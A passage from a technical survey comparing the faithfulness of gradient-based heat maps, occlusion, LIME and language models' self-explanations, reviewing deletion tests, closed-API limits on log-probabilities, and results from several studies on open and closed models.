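Huang and Chan address the problem of length for heat maps with continuous scores. They start from two existing measures, Soft-NC (normalised soft comprehensiveness) and Soft-NS (normalised soft sufficiency), which remove tokens at random instead of cutting off a list. In Soft-NS, a token's score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, is its probability of being kept. In Soft-NC, that probability is $1 - s_i$, so high-scoring tokens are usually removed. Both measures set the embeddings of removed tokens to zero.

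Both measures use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical sets of output probabilities and 1 for sets with nothing in common:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{P(v)} - \sqrt{Q(v)}\right)^2}$$

Let $P$ be the output probabilities for the full text, $P_{\text{keep}}$ those when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, $P_{\text{drop}}$ those when they tend to go, and $P_0$ those when every embedding is zero. Then

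$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; H(P, P_0) - H(P, P_{\text{keep}})\big)}{H(P, P_0)}$$

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H(P, P_{\text{drop}})}{H(P, P_0)}$$

Higher is better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. However, a heat map can do better on both just by having higher scores overall, because it then keeps more tokens under Soft-NS and removes more under Soft-NC. On long film reviews with Llama 3.1-8B, random scores got a higher Soft-NS than Integrated Gradients (0.132 compared with 0.089) because they kept an average of 80 words rather than 18.

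The corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average of the $m$ scores equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one heat map gives three words 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their averages are 0.42 and 0.6. With a target average of 0.6, $\alpha$ is 0.5 for the first map and 1 for the second, which makes the maps identical. They now get the same result, which is correct because they differed only in scale. Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

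They also propose a new gradient method, Grad-ELLM. In each attention layer of a generative model, token $i$ contributes a vector $v_i$ with a weight $\lambda_i$ to the layer's output $o$. Grad-ELLM multiplies this contribution by the gradient of the next token's logit $l$ with respect to $o$, and sets negative results to zero:

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_c \frac{\partial l}{\partial o_c}\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

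Here $c$ runs over the entries of the vectors. The final score combines the results from several layers. These are the averages over five datasets:

| Method | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.454 |
| Gradient times input | 0.878 | 0.504 | 0.493 | 0.467 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.864 | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.458 |
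| Attention weights | 0.768 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Random | 0.779 | 0.427 | 0.499 | 0.365 |

On both models, Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC of the nine methods tested, while no method clearly won on π-Soft-NS. But its lead on Llama comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.398. Soft-NC can exceed 1 when partly removed text shifts the output more than empty text does. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, compared with 0.57 for plain attention weights. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for each model and dataset based on results on these same measures, which favours their method.

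The correction is more convincing than the new method because it removes an obvious unfairness. It also shows how weak the explanations are. On short film reviews with Llama, most methods beat random scores on π-Soft-NS only for targets between about 0.5 and 0.65. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need more context to do the task or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

These measures don't extend easily to chatbots. They need the embeddings and the full output probabilities, which a closed model doesn't provide. Also, the scores in a list of words are all 0 or 1, and raising them to a positive power doesn't change them. So the only way to keep the amount of information equal is to match the number of words.

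### Training models on masked text

Another fix is to train the model on texts with missing words, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches in which half of the texts were complete and the other half had a random share of their tokens masked, from none to all. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, although training took about twice as long. When every token was masked, ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than always guessing the most common label. With no words to go on, it is reasonable to do about as well as that guess, and the new models did.

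They then masked the most important tokens in steps and compared the drop in performance with the drop from masking random tokens. The figures below are the areas between the two performance curves for film reviews, in percent. With signed scores, only words that support the label rank at the top, while with unsigned scores, strong opposing words also rank there.

| Method | With signs | Without signs |
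|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Gradient norm | n/a | 12.2 |

Occlusion did best, as Madsen and colleagues expected, because masked text, which both occlusion and the test use, is now a familiar input to the model. But most of the gap between signed occlusion and the gradient norm comes from the signs. Like the gradient norm, a chatbot's list of words that "mattered" has no signs, so a fair comparison would use the right-hand column or ask the chatbot only for words that support its label.

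Hase and colleagues trained BERT in a similar way, adding copies of the texts with 50% to 95% of their tokens removed. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points, and the differences between ways of removing words almost disappeared. Comprehensiveness also fell, from 55.8 to 31.6 points for the best of many random word sets on a question-answering task. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had made high scores too easy to get.

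That is probably part of the reason, but the training also rewards the model for predicting the right label from the remaining words. A model that has learned to use "wonderful" when "superb" is missing will have a lower comprehensiveness score for "superb", even if it reacts sensibly to masks. The model trained this way is easier to test, but its explanations may not describe the original model.

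For generative models, the most thorough version of this approach is Steerling-8B, which learned from masked text during pre-training. Madsen and colleagues, who built it, require that a faithful explanation predict what happens when someone changes the input, and that the model have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Most chatbots haven't had that training. For instruction-tuned models, the earlier work on RoBERTa suggests a simpler option, which is to say in the prompt that the text may contain redacted passages. This tells the model what a gap means but doesn't replace training, so a researcher would still have to check that the model behaves sensibly when random words are missing.

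## What can be compared when the model is closed?

A deletion test compares a model's output before and after some words are removed. A researcher can read the label's probability directly from BERT or Llama, but the company that runs a closed model decides which numbers outsiders can see. This limits which explanations they can compare with the model's own explanations.

### What the interfaces return

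Some older closed models return log-probabilities, or "logprobs", along with their text. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shows a working request to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. This is enough for occlusion if "negative" is among the 20, because a researcher can then compare its probability with and without each word of the review.

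The strongest recent models return less information. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities and any temperature setting unless they turn off the model's reasoning. They can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, states that the API ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty.

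Google introduced access to probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, but later withdrew it for newer models. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the models named in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* returned none, and was told that this is the intended behaviour for all 3.X models. Access can also end mid-study. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describe requests that worked one day and produced an error the next.

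Even if a reasoning model returned the probability of its label, the number would be hard to use. The model writes some reasoning $r$ before the label $y$, so the probability of the label given only the review $x$ is a sum over everything it might have written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

The interface could return only $P(y \mid x, r)$ for the reasoning the model happened to write. If that reasoning ends with "so the review is negative", the probability of "negative" will be close to 1 whatever the review contains. Deleting "hate" from the review might make the model much less likely to write such reasoning without changing that probability.

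A researcher can't compute a gradient map by querying a closed model, because the backward pass needs the weights of every layer and the intermediate values from the forward pass, and the interface returns neither. Nor can the researcher estimate the gradient numerically. That requires shifting one of the numbers in the embedding of "hate" by a thousandth and measuring the change in the output, but the interface accepts only text, and no text has the shifted embedding. The smallest possible change is to swap or delete a piece of text. This is a large change, like masking "not" in "not good", where the gradient badly underestimated the effect on the loss.

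### Substitutes for a gradient map

Occlusion, which deletes one word at a time and measures how the output changes, is the simplest substitute for gradient-based saliency. An 18-word review takes 19 queries, one for the full text and one for each deletion. The method assumes that the interface returns a score precise enough to show the effect of one word, and that the model processes a text with a missing word much as it processes a complete one.

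If the interface returns only labels, a researcher can estimate a label's probability by repeating the prompt and counting how often that label appears. The replies should be sampled at a temperature of 1, so that they vary as the model's own probabilities do. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject any lower setting. Small effects take many replies to detect. Suppose deleting a word lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.88. With 100 replies to each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.044, more than twice the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes nearly 2,000 replies per version, or about 37,000 for the whole review.

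LIME finds the word scores $w_i$ that best predict the model's output on many copies of the review with random words missing:

$$\min_{w} \sum_m \pi(m) \Big[ f(x_m) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i m_i \Big]^2$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if copy $m$ keeps word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $f(x_m)$ is the model's output for that copy, and $\pi(m)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. LIME assumes that the effects of words roughly add up, which isn't true for "not good". With equal weights on the phrase, each word alone and the empty input, LIME scores "good" 0 and "not" −2, the same as Integrated Gradients, and its predictions of the logit are off by 1 for all four inputs. The choice of weights also affects the explanation. If the two one-word copies count half as much as the full phrase and the empty one a quarter as much, the scores become −0.67 and −2.67, which are closer to occlusion's −2 and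 −4.

Instead of sampling thousands of replies, a researcher can ask the model how confident it is in its label. This assumes that the stated confidence follows the real probability. But the model generates the number as text, and it could write "0.9" both when the probability of its label is 0.97 and when it is 0.88. The researcher also needs to convert confidence in a negative label into a probability for "positive", so "negative, with confidence 0.7" becomes 0.3. Without this conversion, confident negative labels would be treated as positive ones.

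Researchers can also compute gradients on an open model and treat them as an explanation of the closed one. This assumes that both models rely on the same words, and agreement on the label is only weak evidence that they do. Copies of CamemBERT that differed only in their random seed could produce quite different explanations of the same text, and models from two companies have much less in common. Madsen and colleagues make a similar objection to explaining a classifier with edits that a separate model wrote. The open model's heat map can still serve as a guess about which words affect the closed model's label. A researcher can test this guess by deleting the map's top words from the closed model's input and checking whether the label changes more often than when random words are deleted. If it does, the heat map has found words that affect the closed model's label, but its scores still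 measure the open model's gradients.

Researchers may also use an open tokenizer to choose which pieces of text to delete. These pieces may not match the closed model's tokens, so a score for "un" in "unhappy" measures the effect of deleting those two letters, which may not be a single token in the closed model. Deleting whole words avoids this problem.

### ChatGPT on 100 film reviews

In 2023, Huang and colleagues were the first to test chatbot self-explanations against several of these substitutes. They used ChatGPT on 100 short to medium-length film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They could not compute gradients, so they compared ChatGPT's word scores with occlusion and LIME. ChatGPT returned no token probabilities, so they asked it for a confidence between 0 and 1 and used that as the model's output. They ran everything twice, once with the explanation before the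 label and once with it after. Asking for an explanation reduced accuracy somewhat in both cases.

ChatGPT sometimes refused to label a review with missing words, so Huang and colleagues added to the prompt that the sentence need not make sense and that ChatGPT should do its best. LIME was slow. Its standard software makes 5,000 altered copies of each text. Huang and colleagues cut this to ten copies per token, an average of 183 per review, but each explanation still took about 20 minutes.

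They then deleted words in the order of their scores and measured the effects:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Labels flipped by deleting the top word | Share of words deleted before the label flips | Rank correlation with the effect of each deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation first* | | | | | |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 57% | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 50% | −0.02 |
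| Self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 55% | −0.03 |
| *Label first* | | | | | |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 64% | −0.02 |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 56% | 0.02 |
| Self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 56% | −0.01 |

No method was best overall. When ChatGPT gave the label before the explanation, deleting the words it listed as most important flipped 31% of the labels, the same as deleting an equal number of LIME's top words and slightly more than the 29% for the top words from ChatGPT's own scores. Yet the methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues concluded that self-explanations perform about as well as the traditional methods and could replace LIME with less computation, because ChatGPT produces them along with the label.

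Three explanations that name different words but get similar test results could be about equally good, or the test could be unable to separate good explanations from bad ones. Huang and colleagues raise the second possibility, and their data support it.

ChatGPT's stated confidence hardly changed as words were deleted. One review called a film "one of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", and ChatGPT's confidence was 0.90. Deleting "ever" left it at 0.90, and deleting "greatest" lowered it to 0.80. It stayed at 0.80 as further deletions reduced the text to "One of the, movies", then fell to 0.50 when "One" was deleted. By this measure, "One" mattered three times as much as "greatest". ChatGPT may have filled in the missing words, since "one of the … movies" usually continues with praise.

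When ChatGPT gave its explanation before the label, deleting a single word left its confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words, so occlusion scored those words zero. In an average review of 18 words, about 15 were tied at zero, and the software put tied words in random order. When the label came first, 54.5% of the scores were zero. ChatGPT's own rounded scores also had many ties. Deleting words in a largely random order will produce similar results for very different explanations.

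The clearest sign of trouble is in the last column of the table, which measures whether words with higher scores cause larger changes when deleted one at a time. Occlusion should get a perfect 1 on this test, but it got 0.00 and −0.02. Huang and colleagues blame the random ordering of ties, which is probably part of the reason. But with the label first, 45.5% of the words had non-zero scores, and these should still have ranked correctly relative to the words that scored zero. Something else must have gone wrong, perhaps replies that varied between runs or a mistake in the calculation. Whatever the cause, this measure can't be used to rank the other two methods.

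The comparison also lacks a random baseline, so there is no way to tell whether a comprehensiveness of 0.27 is good or poor for ChatGPT. The sample is small, so the gap between 14% and 7% of labels flipped is seven reviews.

"On par" therefore means that this experiment found no difference, which is weak evidence that none exists. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests are at fault, because a person couldn't say precisely how much one word out of twenty matters either. People may not be able to, but a faithful explanation should describe what the model computes. The probability of ChatGPT's label could well have changed with every deletion while its stated confidence stayed at 0.90.

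### Checks that need only a label

Madsen and colleagues avoided confidence scores. Their self-consistency check treats an explanation as a prediction about the model's behaviour and tests it with one more query. If the model lists the words it needs to judge a review, the researcher replaces them with "[REDACTED]" and submits the text in a new chat. The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text. An edit meant to reverse the label passes if the label reverses.

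The check depends on letting the model decline to answer. Huang and colleagues told ChatGPT to do its best with damaged text, which pushed it to guess. Madsen and colleagues instead warned the model that words might be redacted and let it answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown". They used the same prompt for complete and redacted texts, and this had little effect on Llama 2's accuracy.

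They tested three forms of explanation: edits, lists of important words, and redactions that the model made itself. The models were Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, answering multiple-choice questions about a passage (bAbI-1 and MCTest), and deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE). They counted only texts that a model had first classified correctly, because a model that mistakes a positive review for a negative one could "reverse" its label by returning the review unchanged.

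The results varied too much to support a general conclusion. On film reviews, the most faithful explanations were edits for Llama 2, lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. The larger Llama 2 gave faithful edits only for film reviews, and faithful lists only for RTE and bAbI-1. Mistral, one of the smallest models, was far better than all the others at listing the words that decided a review's sentiment. Larger models usually did better, but Falcon 40B did worse than Falcon 7B at redacting bAbI-1 passages, even though only a person and a place matter in these artificial texts.

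Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 70B, so the failures probably did not come from one particular wording. Madsen and colleagues caution that a failure is less informative than a success, since some untested prompt might work. They conclude that users should not trust self-explanations in general, because a model that explains itself well on one task may fail on another.

This test is hard to pass when a review repeats itself, since a list that names "superb" but not "wonderful" would fail. Longer lists pass more easily. Madsen and colleagues set no limit on length, so redacting the whole text would have passed, though they saw no model do that. The pass rate also depends on how readily a model answers "unknown". A cautious model might answer "unknown" whenever it sees several gaps, whichever words are missing. Redacting the same number of random words would show whether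 it does.

Madsen and colleagues argue that masking did no harm because lists and self-made redactions had similar pass rates. They consider a redaction familiar to the model because the model wrote it. This is not very reassuring, since both methods produce a text full of "[REDACTED]", and if the model handles such texts badly, both pass rates will suffer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) raises a broader objection. It argues that checks of this kind measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another, not whether an explanation reflects its inner workings.

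The method would work on any chatbot, yet Madsen and colleagues tested only open models. Companies update closed models often, which makes results impossible to reproduce. The researchers also worried that the licence terms for ChatGPT and GPT-4 could make them financially liable if they showed that the explanations were unfaithful.

A researcher could test a heat map the same way, by redacting as many of its top words as the chatbot listed and seeing which redacted version the model can no longer classify. For a closed model, though, the heat map would have to come from occlusion, LIME or an open model.

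### Matching database records

Teofili and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and the open Llama 3.1-8B matched records of things such as products, restaurants and beers. Seven of the ten datasets are public. Because those might have been in the models' training data, the researchers created three more, including one with 105 text fields in every record.

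They compared self-explanations with two methods that query the model repeatedly. LEMON is a version of LIME for pairs of records. CERTA searches for a third record that would change the model's prediction, then copies its values into one of the original records, field by field, until the prediction changes. A field scores highly if it is often needed to change the prediction.

To measure faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues deleted the top 10% of the features, then 20%, 33%, 50%, 70% and 90%. After each step they calculated the models' F1 score, which combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. The area under the resulting curve is low if accuracy collapses early, so lower is better. These are averages over the ten datasets:

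| Explanation | ChatGPT-5, scoring fields | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation, plain request | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Self-explanation, step-by-step reasoning | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Self-explanation, ten worked examples | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| LEMON | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| CERTA | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The self-explanations were clearly worse than the query-based methods, even with worked examples, and every difference was statistically significant. The gap was larger on the records with 105 fields, where the values were 0.61 to 0.69 for ChatGPT-5's self-explanations and 0.14 for CERTA.

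Some of the other published numbers are doubtful. The results for LEMON and CERTA on ChatGPT-5's words are identical, dataset by dataset, to those on Claude's fields, and the results on Llama's fields are identical to those on its words. At least some of these must be copying errors. The shares of edits that reversed the verdict are also doubtful, because ChatGPT-5 and Llama have identical field-level results for all ten datasets and all three prompts. For Claude, 79% to 83% of its own field-level edits reversed the verdict. CERTA's figure is 100% because it keeps changing a record until the verdict reverses.

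The deletion test also somewhat favours LEMON and CERTA, because they find their scores by altering records. A bigger problem is that the F1 score is zero when a model answers "no match" to every damaged pair, so the test partly measures how fast a model stops reporting matches.

Still, this experiment found differences between methods that tied in the ChatGPT study. It used yes-or-no verdicts on up to 2,293 pairs per dataset, while the ChatGPT study used stated confidence on 100 reviews. A camera's model number may also matter more to a verdict than any single word does to a review's sentiment. The tie in 2023 therefore gives little reason to expect self-explanations to match query-based methods elsewhere.

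With a plain request or step-by-step reasoning, Claude's self-explanations were also much less faithful when its verdict was wrong, which makes them of little use for finding errors. The difference between correct and wrong verdicts was about 0.47 on the faithfulness measure, but only 0.09 with worked examples. It was close to zero for ChatGPT-5, Llama and the query-based methods.

The self-explanations still contained useful information. Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid method, Ellmer, that asks a model for explanations with all three prompts and collects the features it names most often. CERTA or LEMON then tests only those features, and Ellmer adds more if their scores are too low. With CERTA, Ellmer scored 0.03 on ChatGPT-5's fields and 0.05 on Claude's words, close to CERTA alone. Teofili and colleagues report a reduction in text processed of one to two orders of magnitude in their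 results, but of up to one in their summary. Part of Ellmer's success may come from the size of the shortlist, which starts with half of the fields. A random half would often include the decisive field too, so a random shortlist would be a useful comparison.

All of these experiments used a temperature of zero. Anthropic's newer models don't accept that setting, so repeating the study on them would require sampling many verdicts for each altered record. The extra sampling would raise costs most for the methods that did best.

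## Which is more faithful when both explain the same open model?

With an open model such as Llama, a researcher can ask the model which words mattered, compute gradients from the same copy of the model, and delete each set of words from the same text. Fayyaz and colleagues ran the first direct test of this kind in 2024 and concluded that gradients are more faithful. Their data strongly support this conclusion for fine-tuned models on one of three tasks. For models not fine-tuned for the task, the evidence is mixed.

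### Masking the same number of words

Fayyaz and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. In MedicalBios, it decides which of five medical jobs a short biography describes. Annotators had marked the words that justify the correct label. The tests used 300 texts each from e-SNLI and FEVER and about 110 biographies.

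Each method could choose $k$ words, the number the annotators had marked in that text. For the self-explanation, the researchers gave the model the text and the label it had predicted, and asked for the top $k$ words. Three other methods scored the input by its influence on the label word: saliency (the plain gradient), gradient times input, and attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others inside the model. The researchers then masked the chosen words and counted how often the label changed. For comparison, they also masked random words, the annotators' words and the whole text.

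The test failed on e-SNLI because of label collapse, in which a model gives nearly every text the same label. The three models labeled only 31% to 38% of the pairs correctly, about the same as random guessing among three labels. Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time. Masking the whole text changed none of the labels from Mistral and Llama 2. It changed 79% of Llama 3's labels, but masking only selected words changed 15% for words from the self-explanation, 22% to 23% for words from the two gradient methods, and 18% for random words.

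The first FEVER results are also odd because each model had exactly the same flip rate whether the researchers masked the words it named, the annotators' words or the whole text. That rate was 1.7% for Mistral, 0% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Llama 3, while masking random words flipped 12%, 3% and 13%. These figures can't support a comparison, because three such different sets of words are unlikely to tie in all three models by chance. The researchers may have processed these conditions differently or made a mistake.

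Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the correct labels with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Accuracy on e-SNLI and FEVER rose sharply and the models stopped favouring one label so heavily. These are the flip rates afterwards, in percent:

| Task and model | Self-explanation | Attention | Saliency | Gradient times input | Random words | Annotators' words | Whole text |
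|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral | 16 | 44 | 50 | 41 | 27 | 50 | 69 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 2 | 33 | 31 | 47 | 46 | 27 | 50 | 57 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3 | 22 | 30 | 45 | 46 | 28 | 51 | 81 |
| FEVER, Mistral | 7 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 19 | 23 |
| FEVER, Llama 2 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| FEVER, Llama 3 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 9 | 18 | 30 |
| MedicalBios, Mistral | 9 | 12 | 16 | 17 | 3 | 14 | 85 |
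| MedicalBios, Llama 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 17 | 5 | 20 | 73 |
| MedicalBios, Llama 3 | 16 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 1 | 22 | 73 |

Gradient times input beat the self-explanation in all nine rows. On e-SNLI, the gap is far too large to be chance. For Mistral, gradient times input flipped about 100 more of the 300 labels. The other gaps are small. On FEVER, gradient times input flipped only 8 to 13 more labels, partly because even masking the whole text rarely changed the answer. On MedicalBios, the difference was three to nine biographies. Attention weights were no better than the self-explanation in four of the nine rows.

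### What fine-tuning may have broken

The self-explanations from Mistral and Llama 3 did worse on e-SNLI than random words. A list with no information about the model should do about as well as random words, so something besides a lack of information must have lowered these scores.

One likely cause is that the model's lists were too short. Fayyaz and colleagues let each method mask at most $k$ words, but the model could name fewer, or name words that were not in the text. They acknowledge that such replies lower the score. Random selection and gradients always pick words from the text, so the methods could mask different numbers of words despite sharing the same limit. Masking only as many random words as the model had validly named would show how much this matters.

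Fine-tuning may also have damaged the models' ability to explain, since it trained them only to output a label. On e-SNLI, the agreement between Llama 3's named words and the annotators' words fell from 43 to 30, on a scale where random words score 27 and a perfect match scores 100. This agreement fell as accuracy rose over the ten rounds of training (a correlation of −0.90). Such damage can't explain everything, because Mistral's agreement fell less, from 40 to 35, but its self-explanations had the lowest flip rate of the three.

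A fairer test would train the model to give explanations as well as labels. Doi and colleagues designed training data for this. They use a feature-attribution method to find the word that most influences the model's prediction, then build an example reply in which the model names, redacts or edits that word. A model trained on this data might do much better on deletion tests, but it would have learned to imitate an attribution method. Its success would be evidence that a model can learn to report attribution scores, but not that ordinary self-explanations contain them.

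MedicalBios allows a comparison without any fine-tuning, because the original models already labelled 83% to 90% of the biographies correctly. These are their flip rates, in percent:

| Model | Self-explanation | Attention | Saliency | Gradient times input | Random words | Annotators' words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 19 | 25 | 30 | 28 | 6 | 44 |
| Llama 2 | 21 | 25 | 37 | 37 | 16 | 50 |
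| Llama 3 | 37 | 22 | 27 | 29 | 5 | 41 |

Gradients were modestly more faithful for the two older models, Mistral and Llama 2, while the self-explanation was more faithful for Llama 3, the newest. With about 110 biographies, only the gap for Llama 2 is clearly larger than chance would produce. Llama 3's self-explanation beat gradient times input by nine biographies. This table is more relevant to most users than the one for fine-tuned models, because most people who ask a chatbot for reasons have not fine-tuned it.

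Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that low accuracy explains why earlier studies, such as that of Madsen and colleagues, found that faithfulness depended on the model and the task. Label collapse is a good reason to distrust flip rates from a model that can't do the task. But low accuracy is at most part of the reason, because the more faithful method also varied between models on MedicalBios, where all three models were accurate from the start.

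The way the explanations were requested could also have affected the results. For e-SNLI, the model was asked for the words "most relevant to understanding the relationship" between the two sentences, which concerns the text rather than the model's decision. The model was also given its label in a new prompt, with no record of having chosen it, whereas the gradients came from the prompt that produced the label. Under the attribution contract, only the gradients explained the output that the masking test measured.

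### Agreement with the annotators

Fayyaz and colleagues also measured how well each explanation matched the words annotators had marked, this time asking the models to explain the correct label. They used the F1 score, which for two sets of $k$ words is the share of words they have in common. Random words scored 27 on e-SNLI, 34 on FEVER and 22 on MedicalBios, so annotators marked about a fifth to a third of each text.

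| Task and model | Self-explanation, before and after fine-tuning | Gradient times input, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral | 40 → 35 | 40 → 43 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 2 | 46 → 44 | 35 → 46 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3 | 43 → 30 | 45 → 49 |
| FEVER, Mistral | 26 → 26 | 36 → 39 |
| FEVER, Llama 2 | 21 → 20 | 31 → 38 |
| FEVER, Llama 3 | 29 → 33 | 35 → 36 |
| MedicalBios, Mistral | 44 → 45 | 40 → 45 |
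| MedicalBios, Llama 2 | 50 → 50 | 38 → 35 |
| MedicalBios, Llama 3 | 60 → 60 | 46 → 47 |

The researchers conclude that gradients and attention match human annotations better than self-explanations do in most cases. But a third of those cases come from FEVER, where gradient times input was never more than five points above chance. The self-explanations there scored below chance, perhaps because the models had to list many words and listed too few. On MedicalBios, the self-explanations usually matched the annotations better. Before fine-tuning, the closest match on every task came from GPT-4 Turbo, which could only be prompted and scored 53, 43 and 61.

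The table shows that after fine-tuning on e-SNLI, the models' gradients pointed more often to the words people had marked, even though the models were trained only on the labels. In one pair of sentences, the fine-tuned Llama 2 relied on "dog" and "cat", the words the annotators had chosen. A model probably has to rely on such words to do this task correctly, because they make the label correct.

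On e-SNLI after fine-tuning, explanations that matched the annotators better usually flipped more labels too, which makes the flip rates harder to interpret. For Mistral, saliency scored 50 for agreement and flipped 50% of labels, while the self-explanation scored 35 and flipped 16%. The words chosen by the annotators, who had never seen the model, flipped at least as many labels as the best gradient method. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the success of gradients to their basis in the model's internal calculations. On this task, however, any method that identifies the words that determine the answer will do well, whether or not it uses those calculations.

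The Llama 2 results on MedicalBios are better evidence that gradients reveal something about the model itself. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2's self-explanations matched the annotators better than gradient times input did (50 compared with 38) but flipped fewer labels (21% compared with 37%). The gradients must have highlighted words that mattered to Llama 2 but that people would not have picked.

### Asking in the same conversation

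Randl and colleagues found no such advantage for gradients. They compared the methods on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and on Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning them. The models sorted the titles of 200 food recall notices into six kinds of hazard and labelled 200 short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. The food notices usually contain one or two decisive words, such as "salmonella", while the evidence in a film review is more spread out.

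Unlike Fayyaz and colleagues, they asked the model to explain its own decision, in the same conversation and straight after it gave the label. They asked which phrase had most influenced "your assessment". In a separate conversation, they asked for a version of the text that would reverse the label with as few changes as possible. To compare these edits with the other explanations, they treated the words the model had changed as the words it had marked as important.

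They computed three kinds of scores from the model's internals. The first was gradient times input. The second multiplied the attention weights in the last layer by their gradients. The third, inverted gradients, was their own method. It starts from a desired change in the output and works back to the change in the input that would produce it:

$$\Delta e \approx J^{+}\, \Delta z$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and $J^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse, which reverses the effect of $J$ as closely as possible. If the output is a single number, the tokens with the largest gradients receive the largest changes, so the ranking is the same as for the gradient norm.

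Randl and colleagues masked tokens in steps of 20%, once from the most to the least important and once in the opposite order. If an explanation is faithful, the label should flip early in the first case and late in the second. On the food notices, the most faithful explanations overall were the phrases the models named, the human annotations and the inverted gradients. On film reviews, the words changed in the edits and the human annotations did best for the two larger models, and the remaining methods were about equal. The researchers concluded that scores from a model's internals had no advantage in faithfulness.

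The masking steps are too coarse to separate similar explanations. A food notice averages 95 characters, or roughly two dozen tokens, so the first step masks about five of them. If one method ranks "salmonella" first and another ranks it fifth, the first step masks it for both, and they can get the same result. When a model names only one phrase, the software fills the rest of the step with random tokens. A tie in this test is therefore weaker evidence of equal faithfulness than a tie in a test that masks exactly $k$ words.

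Some of the models also showed a form of label collapse that appeared only when the text was masked. Gemma 2B labelled every fully masked food notice "biological", so the label could not flip for the 30% of notices it had already put in that class. Gemma 7B labelled 92% of them "foreign bodies". Llama 3's responses were more sensible, reporting that the text was missing for 83% of the masked notices, but for only 19% of the masked film reviews. A flip can therefore mean either that the model chose a different hazard or that it reported missing text.

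Agreement with human annotations varied with the task. On food notices, both the named phrases and gradient times input correlated with the annotations. On film reviews, the named phrases did so for only some texts, and none of the internal scores did. The inverted gradients never correlated clearly with the annotations, yet they were among the most faithful explanations of the food notices. Randl and colleagues argue that self-explanations are faithful because they mimic human judgement, which happens to pick out the words that matter. This fits the e-SNLI results of Fayyaz and colleagues, where the annotators' words also did well. Neither experiment can test the idea properly, because on easy tasks the word people choose is often the one the model actually relied on.

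### Lists ranked with the test's help

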